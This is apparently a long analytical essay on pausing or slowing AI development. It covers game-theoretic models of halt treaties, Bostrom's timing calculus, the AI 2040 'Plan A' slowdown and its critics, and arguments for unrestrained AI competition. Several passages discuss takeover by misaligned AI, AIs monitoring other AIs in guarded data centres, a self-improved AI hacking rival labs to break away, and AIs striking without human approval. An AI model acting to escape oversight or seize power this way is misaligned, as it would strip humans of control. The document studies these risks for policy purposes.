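Game theory helps explain when two rivals would agree to halt and keep their word. Suppose each government values a mutual halt at 3, a mutual race at 1, halting while the other races at 0, and cheating successfully at 4. If cheating is caught in time, which happens with probability p, both go back to racing. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3p on average, which is less than 3 if p is above one third. Good inspections can therefore sustain an agreement, but they can't start one, because a government that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

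In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) analyzed a fuller version of this game with two countries, one six months behind the other. He also found that both countries racing is always a possible outcome. His main result is that a halt gets harder to sustain the longer it lasts, because both countries keep adding computing power. At the start, the weaker country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the level at which the stronger one stopped. After two years it would need only 5.7 months. The other side has to discover the cheating and respond within that time, so if the time halves, inspectors have to work about twice as hard.

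Eventually the cost of the necessary inspections exceeds what one of the countries gains from the agreement. In Gan's example this happens 18.9 months into the halt, when the time to respond falls below 6.9 months. If both countries also carry out matching safety research that the other can verify, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. If inspections cost half as much, it lasts 31.8 months. If they cost twice as much, the countries would need almost 14 months to respond, which they never have, so they never agree.

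Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the model, and they could easily be wrong by years. The direction of the effect is more reliable, and it is discouraging for a halt meant to last decades. The effect is worse when the countries are evenly matched. If the weaker country had as much computing power as the stronger one, it would catch up in 4.4 months from the start. But in Gan's equations, the time to respond shrinks only because computing power grows. If a treaty froze the world's stock of AI chips, that time would stay at 12 months or more, so a cap on chip production would lengthen the halt as well as prevent a jump at the end. The draft treaty tracks new chips but doesn't cap them. The managed slowdown in *AI 2040* also has to keep the time to respond from shrinking too far as computing power grows.

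Gan treats inspections as costing only money. He notes that the political scientists Coe and Vaynman instead attribute the rarity of arms control to the risk that a country revealing enough to prove it is complying will also show its enemy where to attack. Data centres that handle military work would raise this problem immediately. Few governments have got far enough to face it yet, and past treaties on dangerous technologies took 13 years or more.

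### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence might save most of them by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to a risky operation for a fatal heart condition. Suppose people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well, and that launching it now carries a probability x of killing everybody. Launching raises average life expectancy if

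(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Few people would launch now if a short wait made it much safer, so Bostrom also calculates the best time to launch. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40 in his model) and m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400). The risk of disaster starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r as safety research continues. The best waiting time is

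t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. With a starting risk of 50%, people should wait 3.9 years if research halves the risk each year and 9.4 years if it cuts the risk by 10% a year. If research cuts it by only 1% a year, they should launch at once, because waiting gains too little.

The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of 1/40 means some 200 million deaths a year, but the real figure is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. With the real figure, the wait of 3.9 years becomes more than five. About 0.8% of the people now alive would die during a year's delay, so for them the delay is worth accepting if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

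Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build AGI and then pause, usually for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to advance fastest at that stage because researchers will have the real system to study. Scher and colleagues want to stop before then because they doubt that anyone could study such a system safely. A late pause also requires a leader far enough ahead to stop alone or rivals who will stop together, and Bostrom estimates current leads at a few months.

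Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today. Including future generations would make the loss from delay tiny, as in Hendrycks's argument about colonising galaxies. Bostrom wrote in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. In a preface to another copy of the paper, he said he had put off an analysis that includes future people and might never do it. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

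Bostrom's calculation leaves out long-run selection, although he wrote one of the earliest papers on it. He assumes that a successful launch brings a low death rate that never rises. Later competition could raise it, for example if faster-growing agents outbid people for the resources people need to live. If such competition had a 1% chance of killing everyone in any given year, life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 93 years instead of 1,400, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 57%. A halt would lower that yearly 1% only if governments used the time to decide which agents could multiply.

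## AI 2040: Plan A, a slowdown run by the United States and China

If an agreement to halt AI gets harder to keep every year, as Gan's model suggests, governments could instead agree to develop it slowly and try to finish before the agreement breaks down. In July 2026, the nonprofit AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario in which Daniel Kokotajlo and five colleagues work out what this might involve. They recommend this plan, which they call Plan A, but don't predict that it will happen. In their scenario, the plan lets the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

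### How the agreement would work

In the scenario, an American president proposes the deal in 2029 and China accepts. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the authors had America make only good decisions but tried to have every other country act in its own interest, including by cheating. They think China might agree because it also fears losing control of AI, and because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

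The two governments would start with chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the governments could order the factories to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check. They would trace chips already sold, much as Scher and colleagues propose, then move them into licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. Alexander says they could find 98.5% of existing chips. The consultant Hamamoto (2026) notes in *What Is AI 2040?* that the scenario itself is slightly more optimistic, with each side confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

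For the first year nobody trains new models, though people keep using existing ones. Research restarts in 2030. Companies must now publish how they train their models, which lets dozens of firms in many countries catch up with the leaders. Both governments raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same time and by the same amount. They steer companies towards bigger training runs rather than better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm.

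In 2035, when AIs match the best human experts in every field, the governments stop raising the limit on AI capabilities. For five years these AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres, watched by AIs from other companies and countries. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. If the research succeeds, the governments hand the AIs final control of things like nuclear weapons in 2040, and a careful advance to superintelligence begins. If it fails, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox, the pause can continue indefinitely.

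Plan A can tolerate some hidden chips because legal ones soon vastly outnumber them. Hamamoto's figures imply that the world has the equivalent of about 280 million H100s when the deal begins. If China owned 8% of them and hid 1.5% of its stock, it would have about 340,000 secret chips. That would be disastrous under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, since those chips working together could finish a training run at the treaty's limit in under two hours. But in Plan A the world has the equivalent of 60 billion H100s by 2034, and Plan A estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

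### Keeping growth level

Once AIs and robots do most of the work, economies could grow faster than any country ever has. In the scenario, output rises by about 50% in 2032 alone. Alexander gives an example of the danger. If America grows by 150% a year and China by 100%, their economies multiply by 2.5 and 2 each year. Over ten years America gains on China by a factor of

(2.5 / 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3

and could easily crush it. In the terms used for restrained and unrestrained agents, the growth gap d is ln(2.5/2), or about 0.22 a year.

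To prevent this, the governments allow AI-driven growth only in special economic zones that they all monitor. They also cap growth at one doubling a year by issuing a limited number of tradable permits for computing power, as Rodriguez and Cox describe. They divide the world's computing power and robots, with 35% going to the United States, 20% to China and 45% to everybody else. Unlike Bostrom's single country with a tax on outsourcing, each state has neighbours under the same limits, so the gap between states stays near zero while the deal holds.

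In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the two governments enforce the deal through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China builds its own in Canada, where the United States could do the same. Each country's chips also stop working unless the other keeps sending them encrypted permission to continue. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected rivals to deter each other by threatening sabotage, whereas in Plan A the governments agree on the targets in advance and put them within reach.

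### Why the authors would not go slower

A longer slowdown would leave more time for alignment research, but Alexander gives several reasons to finish within a decade or two, mainly that the deal may not last. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for a few decades before Russia and the United States let the last one expire in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Alexander also argues that a secret project would eventually catch up.

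Better algorithms would also make cheating easier. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, training a frontier model on ordinary devices would require linking 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. If there are 6 billion of them, that is at least 300 million machines, too many to recruit in secret. But if algorithms kept improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, about 5,000 machines would be enough after ten years. Plan A is meant to slow this trend by discouraging research on algorithms, but its rule that companies must publish their research works against that goal.

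Finally, delay leaves people exposed to dangers that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. This reason allows a somewhat longer wait than the others, but Alexander would still wait decades rather than centuries. He would accept a much longer wait once aligned AIs control the weapons. He would give them until 2100 if they said they needed that long to be sure superintelligence is safe.

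### The odds on the alternatives

AI 2040 compares Plan A with other ways America might respond. One of its authors, Eli Lifland, estimated how each plan would turn out if the government attempted it from early 2029. Five authors also estimated how likely each plan is to happen. The table uses figures that Hamamoto took from the authors' supplement. In it, the takeoff is the period from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over the world.

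| Plan | What happens | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | America and China slow down together | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | America sabotages Chinese AI projects to gain time for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | America slows its own companies by law | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
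| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at almost full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. He gives no figures for Plan S, an indefinite shutdown. Rodriguez and Cox give slightly higher odds, 5% to 20%, that something like Plan A will happen. They report that Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does.

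The authors disagree most about how dangerous racing would be. Kokotajlo gives humanity a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D, while Ryan Greenblatt gives it 55%. The authors' estimates for Plan A all fall between 70% and 81%. So Plan A improves the odds by at least 60 percentage points on Kokotajlo's view but by at most 26 on Greenblatt's. Greenblatt should therefore be willing to give up much less for it.

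Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so slowing the Americans slows the Chinese as well. If he is right, a leading country can restrain itself for a while without losing as much ground as Bostrom feared.

### Dry tinder

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. While the ceiling holds AI back, factories keep making chips, and total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve themselves, about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as without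 a deal. In 2040 it would be about 600 times as fast, so a process that might have taken a year could be over in a day. Cheats could also immediately use all the algorithms that regulators had banned.

This is a much larger version of the compute overhang that critics of a pause describe, and Plan A relies on the threat to destroy data centres to contain it. Davidson doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. If America broke the deal, China would not punish it for fear that America would destroy China's data centres in return, just as fear of retaliation keeps nuclear rivals from firing. Each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy.

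Retaliation might even weaken the side that had kept its word. Each country stores its older chips out of the rival's reach, and China has far fewer of them. The destruction reduces China's computing power from more than half of America's to a tenth of it.

Davidson suggests that highly reliable AIs could bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat believable, but a malfunction could start a war, as in Critch's story of two automatic retaliation systems.

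Davidson leans towards banning new chip factories and data centres at first, and letting AI improve slowly through better algorithms. That would leave much less computing power for a sudden surge in AI progress if the deal failed, and in Gan's model it would also help the deal last. But algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and the most efficient AIs may reason in ways that people can't read. Davidson argues that governments could start with his version and switch to Plan A later, but would be very reluctant to demolish data centres they had already built.

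Whether the dry tinder makes the plan a bad bet depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 90% if the deal lasts until 2040 and 10% if it collapses. Someone who accepts Lifland's 25% estimate of that chance in a race should prefer the plan if the deal has more than about a 19% chance of lasting. For someone who puts the chance at 70% in a race, the deal would need more than a 75% chance of lasting.

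### Where the competition goes

Plan A would remove much of the selection among states while it lasted, but selection among AI agents would continue. Dozens of companies would sell similar agents, and Kokotajlo expects them to compete for customers as food companies do, with the equivalent of an ingredient label on every product. The permits that cap computing power would limit how many agents can run, but not which ones. Companies could trade these permits, so the permits would tend to go to whoever runs the most profitable agents.

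In the scenario, the population of AIs doubles once or twice a year. If restrained agents doubled once a year and unrestrained agents doubled twice, the unrestrained agents would grow from 1% of all agents in 2035 to about 24% in 2040, even if nobody trained a more capable model.

Governments could use the inspections to enforce a rule about copying agents, as they could under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. Rivals and auditors could also see what behaviour a company had rewarded in training. However, the work agents do for customers stays private, and buyers choose between agents based on that work. None of the plan's founding principles restricts which agents companies may copy.

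People would also lose leverage, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. In the scenario, the share of American adults in work falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. People live on a dividend from permit fees, paid by a government that hardly needs their work. Hamamoto says the dividend rises to about $1 million a year per person by 2035. After the handover in 2040, people could no longer shut the AIs down. Alexander expects elected leaders to keep making everyday decisions, and aligned AIs to refuse an order to launch the missiles in a coup.

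He also expects each country either to give its AIs its own values or to leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs would then settle any conflicts through "incomprehensible economic bargaining among themselves". A single bargain isn't selection, because nothing spreads by copying, but its terms would depend on each side's strength in 2040 and what it stood to lose if the talks failed. Carlsmith's critics described a game in which the player who minded a disaster more gave way to the other, and a ruler who cared little about the damage could gain in the same way. So could a government that let its AI make concessions and threats without human approval, if its rival insisted on checking each one.

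The plan therefore shifts the pressure to drop restraints from economic growth to bargaining, at least between states. This is an improvement if the bargain is permanent and everyone can enforce it, because the pressure then acts only once. If either side can reopen the terms, competition resumes between AIs that people can't follow.

### A long pause after unipolarity

David Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office but was giving his own views, thinks "AI 2040: Plan A" isn't clear enough about where its plan leads. He expects rivalry between great powers to end in unipolarity, where nobody can resist the strongest state or coalition, probably within our lifetimes. Otherwise, hostile powers would have to keep building smarter AIs and pointing weapons at each other forever, even in space, without any of them gaining a decisive lead and using it.

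In the authors' own scenarios, Plans B and C end in war between America and China, or something close to it. Matolcsi thinks Plan A would lead to unipolarity too, though more peacefully. Some of the nine nuclear powers may refuse to disarm, and small countries could eventually build terrible weapons of their own. If people could only protect themselves from an Eritrean bioweapon by living in a bunker or being injected with tiny robots, he says, voters would ask why nobody had stopped Eritrea from making it. He therefore expects the coalition to use AI to inspect every country and to disable the weapons of those that refuse a deal, perhaps with bee-sized drones that cut the missiles' wires. He hopes the coalition would still respect the sovereignty of countries that accepted.

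Once one side has won or everybody has joined, nobody needs superintelligence to keep up with a rival, so Matolcsi asks why the coalition should still build it. Keeping the peace is a fairly narrow job, and he thinks a large group of AIs about as capable as humans could do it. If people could upload minds, he would trust a billion copies of certain people to do it. Superintelligence is much harder to get right, because each generation of AIs has to pass its values to a smarter one, and the AIs' thinking may change in ways humans can't understand. If each step had a 95% chance of preserving the right values, ten steps would preserve them about 60% of the time. AIs that keep the peace and build no successors would avoid those steps.

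The peacekeeping AIs would still have to be very trustworthy. The arrangement would last only if a major power that wanted to leave could not switch them off or defeat them. So a mistake in their values, though Matolcsi thinks it is easier to avoid than one in a superintelligence's, could be just as permanent.

He would prefer to stop AI development sooner, and recommends stopping at unipolarity at the latest. Five or ten years is only about two election cycles, which he considers too short for voters to understand and accept what they are creating. He would like a generation or two to grow up alongside limited AIs and decide for themselves. To keep the pause from lasting forever, he suggests setting dates in advance, such as resuming development after 100 years and launching the first colonising ship after 200 unless 80% of people vote against it.

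Matolcsi combines two remedies that usually divide people who worry about selection. He accepts a single dominant power, but wants it to stop once it can keep the peace. Its AIs would prevent invasions, terrible weapons and the building of superintelligence. They wouldn't tax outsourcing or decide which agents companies could copy, as Bostrom's singleton might. But a hundred years is long enough for selection to let an unrestrained 1% catch up with the rest, even with a growth advantage of only 0.05 a year. The peacekeepers could enforce a rule against this, but they would then need broader powers and more trust, and Matolcsi hopes to keep the trust required low.

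One reader worried that the peacekeepers would drift out of alignment over the decades. Matolcsi replied that he would be very surprised if AIs wise enough to be trusted with building a superintelligence were not wise enough to notice their own drift. Exact copies that never change can't evolve, but peacekeepers with their own memories and tools would differ from one another. The coalition would have to make sure that nobody kept the differences that made them harder to control.

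### Russell's prediction and the danger of stagnation

Around 1950, the philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar forecast. He wrote that by the end of the century humanity would die out, civilisation would collapse after an enormous loss of life, or a single government would rule the world. None of these happened, and a critic asked Matolcsi why his prediction should do better.

Matolcsi thinks Russell was unlucky as well as overconfident. He guesses that the true chance of nuclear war or something close to world government by 2000 was about 50%. Russell had seen technology speed up throughout his life and couldn't know that progress in weapons would slow down. In 2000 the hydrogen bomb was still the most powerful weapon, and nobody had a reliable defence against missiles. Matolcsi expects AI to restart rapid progress and make Russell's reasoning apply again.

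The critic answered that Russell's fear didn't depend on new inventions, because Russell expected an atomic war as soon as the Soviet Union had enough bombs. Instead, both sides came to accept that neither could win, and in 1972 they signed a treaty limiting missile defences. This is a good point against Matolcsi, since it is evidence that armed rivals can stay in balance and even agree to protect it. Another reader thought America's dominance in 2000 partly bore Russell out. Matolcsi disagreed, because America couldn't have disarmed China even then and is less dominant now.

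The record since 1950 limits how quickly we should expect such a balance to fail. If the chance of world war or world government had been 5% each year, the chance of seeing neither for 76 years would be only about 2%. If the yearly chance had been 2%, that figure would be about 22%, so the peace would not be very surprising, yet the chance of one or the other within the next 50 years would still be 64%. Matolcsi's forecast is therefore compatible with the failure of Russell's prediction, but history offers little support for it. He points out that the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 states in 1648 and that about seven countries now cover the same land, but the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today. Some readers cited Richard Ngo's suspicion that people find central control natural partly because it is easier to imagine.

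Another objection is that the pause might never end. A government that had just won permanent power might care more about keeping it than about improving the world. One reader would rather trust a thoughtful AI with the future than today's political leaders or the heads of AI companies. Matolcsi's dates would help only if somebody could make a coalition too powerful to resist keep to them. The peacekeeping AIs might enforce the dates if their instructions included them from the start and the coalition couldn't rewrite those instructions.

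Matolcsi considers stagnation the smaller risk. He says that if later generations never feel ready for superintelligence, perhaps they shouldn't build it, and that humanlike AIs with a few narrow superhuman tools might still allow a future nearly as good. Suppose a long pause had a 10% chance of becoming permanent, and a permanent pause would lose half of the future's value. The expected loss would be 5%, so the pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of losing everything by more than five percentage points.

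### Objections from both sides

Zvi Mowshowitz collected dozens of responses to the plan in his *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Nate Soares of MIRI called the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he doubts it would work. He expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers, and thinks an honest researcher would probably tell everyone to stop. He hopes the attempt would produce enough evidence to persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S.

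The authors have some sympathy for this and say a shutdown might be better than their own plan. They still recommend Plan A because they expect a shutdown to collapse within a decade or so, with less alignment research completed by then. Some supporters of a shutdown would also dismantle the chip industry. A defender of Plan A replied that this would make a secret project with 100,000 chips more dangerous, because no legal project would be pulling ahead of it. Inspectors would have to find almost every chip under a shutdown, while under Plan A they could miss some but would have to catch a violation at a known data centre within days or hours.

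Critics also object to the division of computing power, for opposite reasons. Davidson worries that America would be giving China the means to win a race if the deal broke down, which could end in a single global dictator. Others say that China would never accept a deal that left it permanently behind, as a split of 35% to 20% would.

Maxwell Tabarrok, arguing for acceleration, asked what anyone could have learned about making Anthropic's Mythos model safe by pausing in 2023. He argued that companies improve alignment because customers want products they can control, so safety tends to improve along with capability. Thomas Larsen, the plan's lead author, replied that under Plan A, developers quickly bring AI to the level of top human experts and only then pause. Alexander goes further and promises accelerationists more growth in the 2030s than they themselves expect.

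Many economists would not believe that promise. According to Hamamoto, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that 50% growth in a single year "isn't really science fantasy" only in certain scenarios, which he seriously doubts are realistic. If he is right, the dividend shrinks, but so does the danger of one country far outgrowing another. After a decade, a country growing at 3% a year would be only about 10% further ahead of one growing at 2%, not nine times larger.

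The writer Ramez Naam called the plan's restrictions "profoundly authoritarian", though he accepted that this was not the intent. He thinks they violate the spirit of the American constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches, all to guard against a threat he considers made up. Alexander replies that governments would watch specialised chips, not people's phones and laptops. That distinction holds only while training a dangerous model takes enormous amounts of hardware, which is another reason the plan is meant to finish within a couple of decades.

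Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the two sides' underlying disagreement is about how powerful AI will become. He would oppose the plan if superintelligence were decades away, but if it is due in 2030, he finds every alternative even more naive. Because he is unsure which is true, he suggests that both sides agree now on events that would make them much more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or an exceptionally severe pandemic. Both could accept, since accelerationists don't expect these events and people who fear AI do. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, since developers have already rushed past several points that people used to call red lines.

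## The case for letting many AIs compete without a pause

Nearly every plan so far would slow or end the competition between AIs. Some writers would instead let many AIs of similar strength keep competing, because they think an authority able to stop the competition would be more dangerous than the competition. They disagree about why competition is tolerable, and only some of them want AI to develop faster.

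### Hanson on our descendants

Robin Hanson agrees with Bostrom and Hendrycks that competition will change what our descendants value, but he doesn't think AI is special in this respect. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that human cultures differ enormously and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He thinks this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, forty years would bring as much cultural change as 2,000 years do now. Old people would then live among more powerful descendants with very foreign values, even if nobody built an AI.

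In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson goes further and calls AIs our descendants. He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of people and their descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He argues that developers are giving AIs our taste for laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and that AIs will pass these on when they help to build new AIs. He writes that natural selection "does not approve" of favouring your own generation over later ones, and compares fearing AIs to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case the settlers' descendants one day dominate those who stayed.

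Hanson, though, counts an AI as our descendant only to the extent that it keeps our culture. If competition removed laughter and friendship, the remaining AIs would inherit little from us, and selection would favour humans who resisted them. So the argument assumes that competing AIs would keep our culture, which is much of what people worried about selection doubt. What selection favours also doesn't settle what anyone should want. Selection favours men who donate to sperm banks, for example, but Hanson would presumably agree that this alone doesn't mean men should want to donate.

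In an exchange in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson's opponent suggests that only instrumental values change much, while core values such as experiencing happiness stay the same, perhaps because humans share a biology. Hanson answers that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. If his opponent is right about biology, it would help keep the core values of human descendants stable, but not those of AIs. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) discusses Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a mind's training is a poor guide to what it will want in new circumstances. The title suggests the objection that such a strict standard would also condemn humans who change.

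One reader objected that AI might kill everybody, which ordinary cultural change does not do. Hanson has said that this is hardly something to expect, but he explained in the comments on that remark that expecting an event means giving it a chance above 50%. His remark is therefore consistent with a 30% chance of extinction. Elsewhere he says the chance of AIs killing all humans soon is low, and he places a high value on a successful AI civilisation even without humans. If such a civilisation were worth 80% of one that included us, a 10% chance of human extinction would reduce the future's expected value by 2%. If an AI civilisation without humans were worthless, the reduction would be 10%. Neither figure includes the deaths of people now alive as a separate wrong.

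### His reply to Alexander

Alexander wanted a superintelligent Gardener because he expected competition to destroy everything we value. Hanson replies that competition has gone on for four billion years without doing so. Animals have had brains for at least half a billion years, about a hundred billion humans have lived, and he thinks those lives were on average worth living. He accepts "modest" changes in values as a result of competition. If our descendants came to talk mostly by text and lost interest in music, he wouldn't think that terrible enough to justify gambling on an AI god. He would consider the gamble only if he were quite sure that every other path led to almost nothing.

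He has no blueprint for escaping bad equilibria, and recommends trying promising solutions on a small scale and copying those that work. This is a form of selection that people can steer.

Bostrom had already challenged this use of the record, since anyone able to look back on it must be living where things went well. The record also comes from a world where nobody could copy a mind, and where a creature had to sustain all its faculties to benefit from any one of them. Hanson also forecasts that descendants will come to value reproduction directly, which fits badly with the word "modest" because it would make them similar to Carlsmith's locust-like agents. A world of text-lovers without music would be a far milder change than the one Hanson predicts.

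### Competent governments and committees that never say yes

Hanson has long worried that a world government might decay, let civilisation destroy itself or forbid people to colonise space. He used to take some comfort in the thought that governments are too clumsy to run a world. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that this clumsiness may have been a great benefit, because it left room for the competition that kept cultures adapted to their circumstances. He believes that many cultures have since drifted into habits that can't sustain them because selection is already too weak, and that strengthening it, mainly through capitalism, would correct this.

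He also invented futarchy, a system in which people choose goals and betting markets are used to choose policies. He hopes it would work much better than present governments, but that creates a new danger. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might prevent rivals from arising while humanity shrank comfortably towards extinction.

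Econlib's *What the Future* (2005) argues that a totalitarian state lasts only if it raises successors who believe in it. If the state shuts them off from freer countries, it falls behind those countries, but if it doesn't, they lose faith. A world government would escape this dilemma, which is why Assadi feared a global tyranny might last. The post also warns against any technology that solves the succession problem, as an AI ruler that never died would.

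In *This Time Is Always Different*, Hanson bases his case against a pause on history. He says that regions that blocked big changes have done badly on average, and that nobody has seen a committee wait until a change looked good and then allow it. He says committees have typically kept blocking, and gives nuclear energy as the classic example. A global committee on AI would also need powers he calls "scary huge", and, like Belrose, he thinks people would learn little during a pause.

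Two of his readers found weaknesses in this evidence. If opponents of a change usually win when they are right, the changes that went ahead are a favourable sample, and their good record is weak evidence about the ones that were stopped. Regions that blocked a change also suffered partly because other regions carried on, whereas under a global pause no region would fall behind the others. But this second point also counts against a pause, because no other region would be showing the committee what it was missing.

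The sides also disagree about how long a pause would last. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that there is a considerable chance of an open-ended ban that nobody formally chose. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of never restarting is low, and compares the worry to that of a person on fire who refuses to have the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. Anyone who opposes a pause both because it might collapse within a few years and because it might last forever has to split the probability between those outcomes. Gan's model of a halt suggests that early collapse is the more likely of the two.

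Instead of a pause, Hanson proposes insurance against job losses and legal liability to "modestly deter" the worst outcomes. Liability is a weak deterrent for very large harms. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is $10 billion, and liability gives it a reason to avoid only a hundredth of the harm. Compulsory insurance could raise that share, but no insurer could cover the end of civilisation.

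He therefore advises leaving the speed alone. Although he thinks the world is going badly because of too many big cultural changes, he sees no useful way to slow change overall and little reason to block a few changes at random.

One participant in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* takes a similar position, summing up the choice as "selection vs committee". The participant argues that a pause would be worse than going fast, because it probably wouldn't last and would create destructive incentives in the meantime, but doesn't claim that going fast is safe. This argument depends on a low opinion of committees rather than faith in selection, so someone with a slightly better opinion of committees could accept the rest and still want a pause.

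### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationists (e/acc) trust selection. Guillaume Verdon, who uses the pseudonym Beff Jezos, started the movement online with others. He is a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google X and then founded a computing company. Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* presents e/acc as a counterforce to people who want less growth or expect doom.

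Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argue from physics that matter with energy flowing through it can rearrange itself to capture more of that energy, and that arrangements that do this well preserve and copy themselves. The physicist Jeremy England studies this under the name dissipative adaptation, and the accelerationists see life as its product. They think intelligence continues the process by finding more energy to use, and that companies are part of it too. According to Mother Jones, Jezos called giving to charity a waste because a charitable gift, unlike a corporation, is not a "self-sustaining/growing organism". Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes the movement's claim that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". The movement concludes that people should help it along by putting their money into building technology as quickly as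 possible.

The *Notes* also address the fear that the winners will have no inner life. Jezos and bayeslord see no need to worry about "zombie" forms of higher intelligence, because conscious ones would have a thermodynamic and evolutionary advantage. Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers scenario relies on the opposite guess, that modules that feel nothing may do the same work more efficiently. Nobody has measured whether consciousness helps a system capture energy, so the accelerationists are relying on hope where their argument most needs evidence.

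Even if the physics in this argument is right, it doesn't follow that what survives is good. A forest fire captures energy and spreads, but that doesn't make it good. In the simulated market that charged agents by the token, the surviving agents got about nine in ten answers wrong. They survived because they suited that market, and a different payment rule would have produced different survivors.

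Critics call it a fallacy to go from "the universe does this" to "we should do this." They report that accelerationists tend to answer that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. But that answer is about whether technological growth is inevitable, not whether it is good. If nothing can stop growth, a pause is merely futile and nobody needs to speed growth up, but if a pause could work, people have to decide whether they want growth.

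Judging by survival also gives accelerationists no reason to oppose a world government, since one that suppressed every competitor for a million years would meet that standard better than any company. They could reply that such a government would grow more slowly than free competitors and that growth is the real standard, but by that standard the best possible future is one dominated by Carlsmith's locusts.

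A weaker version of the argument is more persuasive. When people can choose freely and walk away, the products that last are often useful, so survival in a market is some evidence of value. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, by a sympathiser who calls himself more moderate in practice, may be closer to this version. But the strength of this evidence depends on how well buyers can check what they are buying and whether the products harm other people. The weaker version therefore supports speed only where checking keeps up with development.

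### Millidge: why one AI might not win

Millidge, who argued that competition sometimes produces kindness, also leans weakly towards expecting a world of many comparable AIs rather than a world under one AI. He calls the first "AI polytheism" and the second "AI monotheism".

For one AI to break away, he says, it must double its capability through self-improvement in much less time than its lead over its nearest rival. Today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens a second, and training a successor takes three to six months, so a developer with a three-month lead could finish at most one generation before its rival started the next. Early writers thought doublings might take seconds or hours because they imagined an AI thinking at the speed of a computer's processor. Returns on self-improvement also seem to diminish, and new data centres and power stations take months or years to build.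 He admits that the software around a model can improve much faster than the model itself, and that an AI might learn new skills without any retraining.

The leader would then have to turn its intelligence into power before the others caught up. Winning elections or buying all the chips would probably take too long, but hacking rival laboratories might not. Millidge thinks cyber defence generally has the advantage, especially with AI security engineers, but suspects that a fully self-improved superintelligence would be very good at attack.

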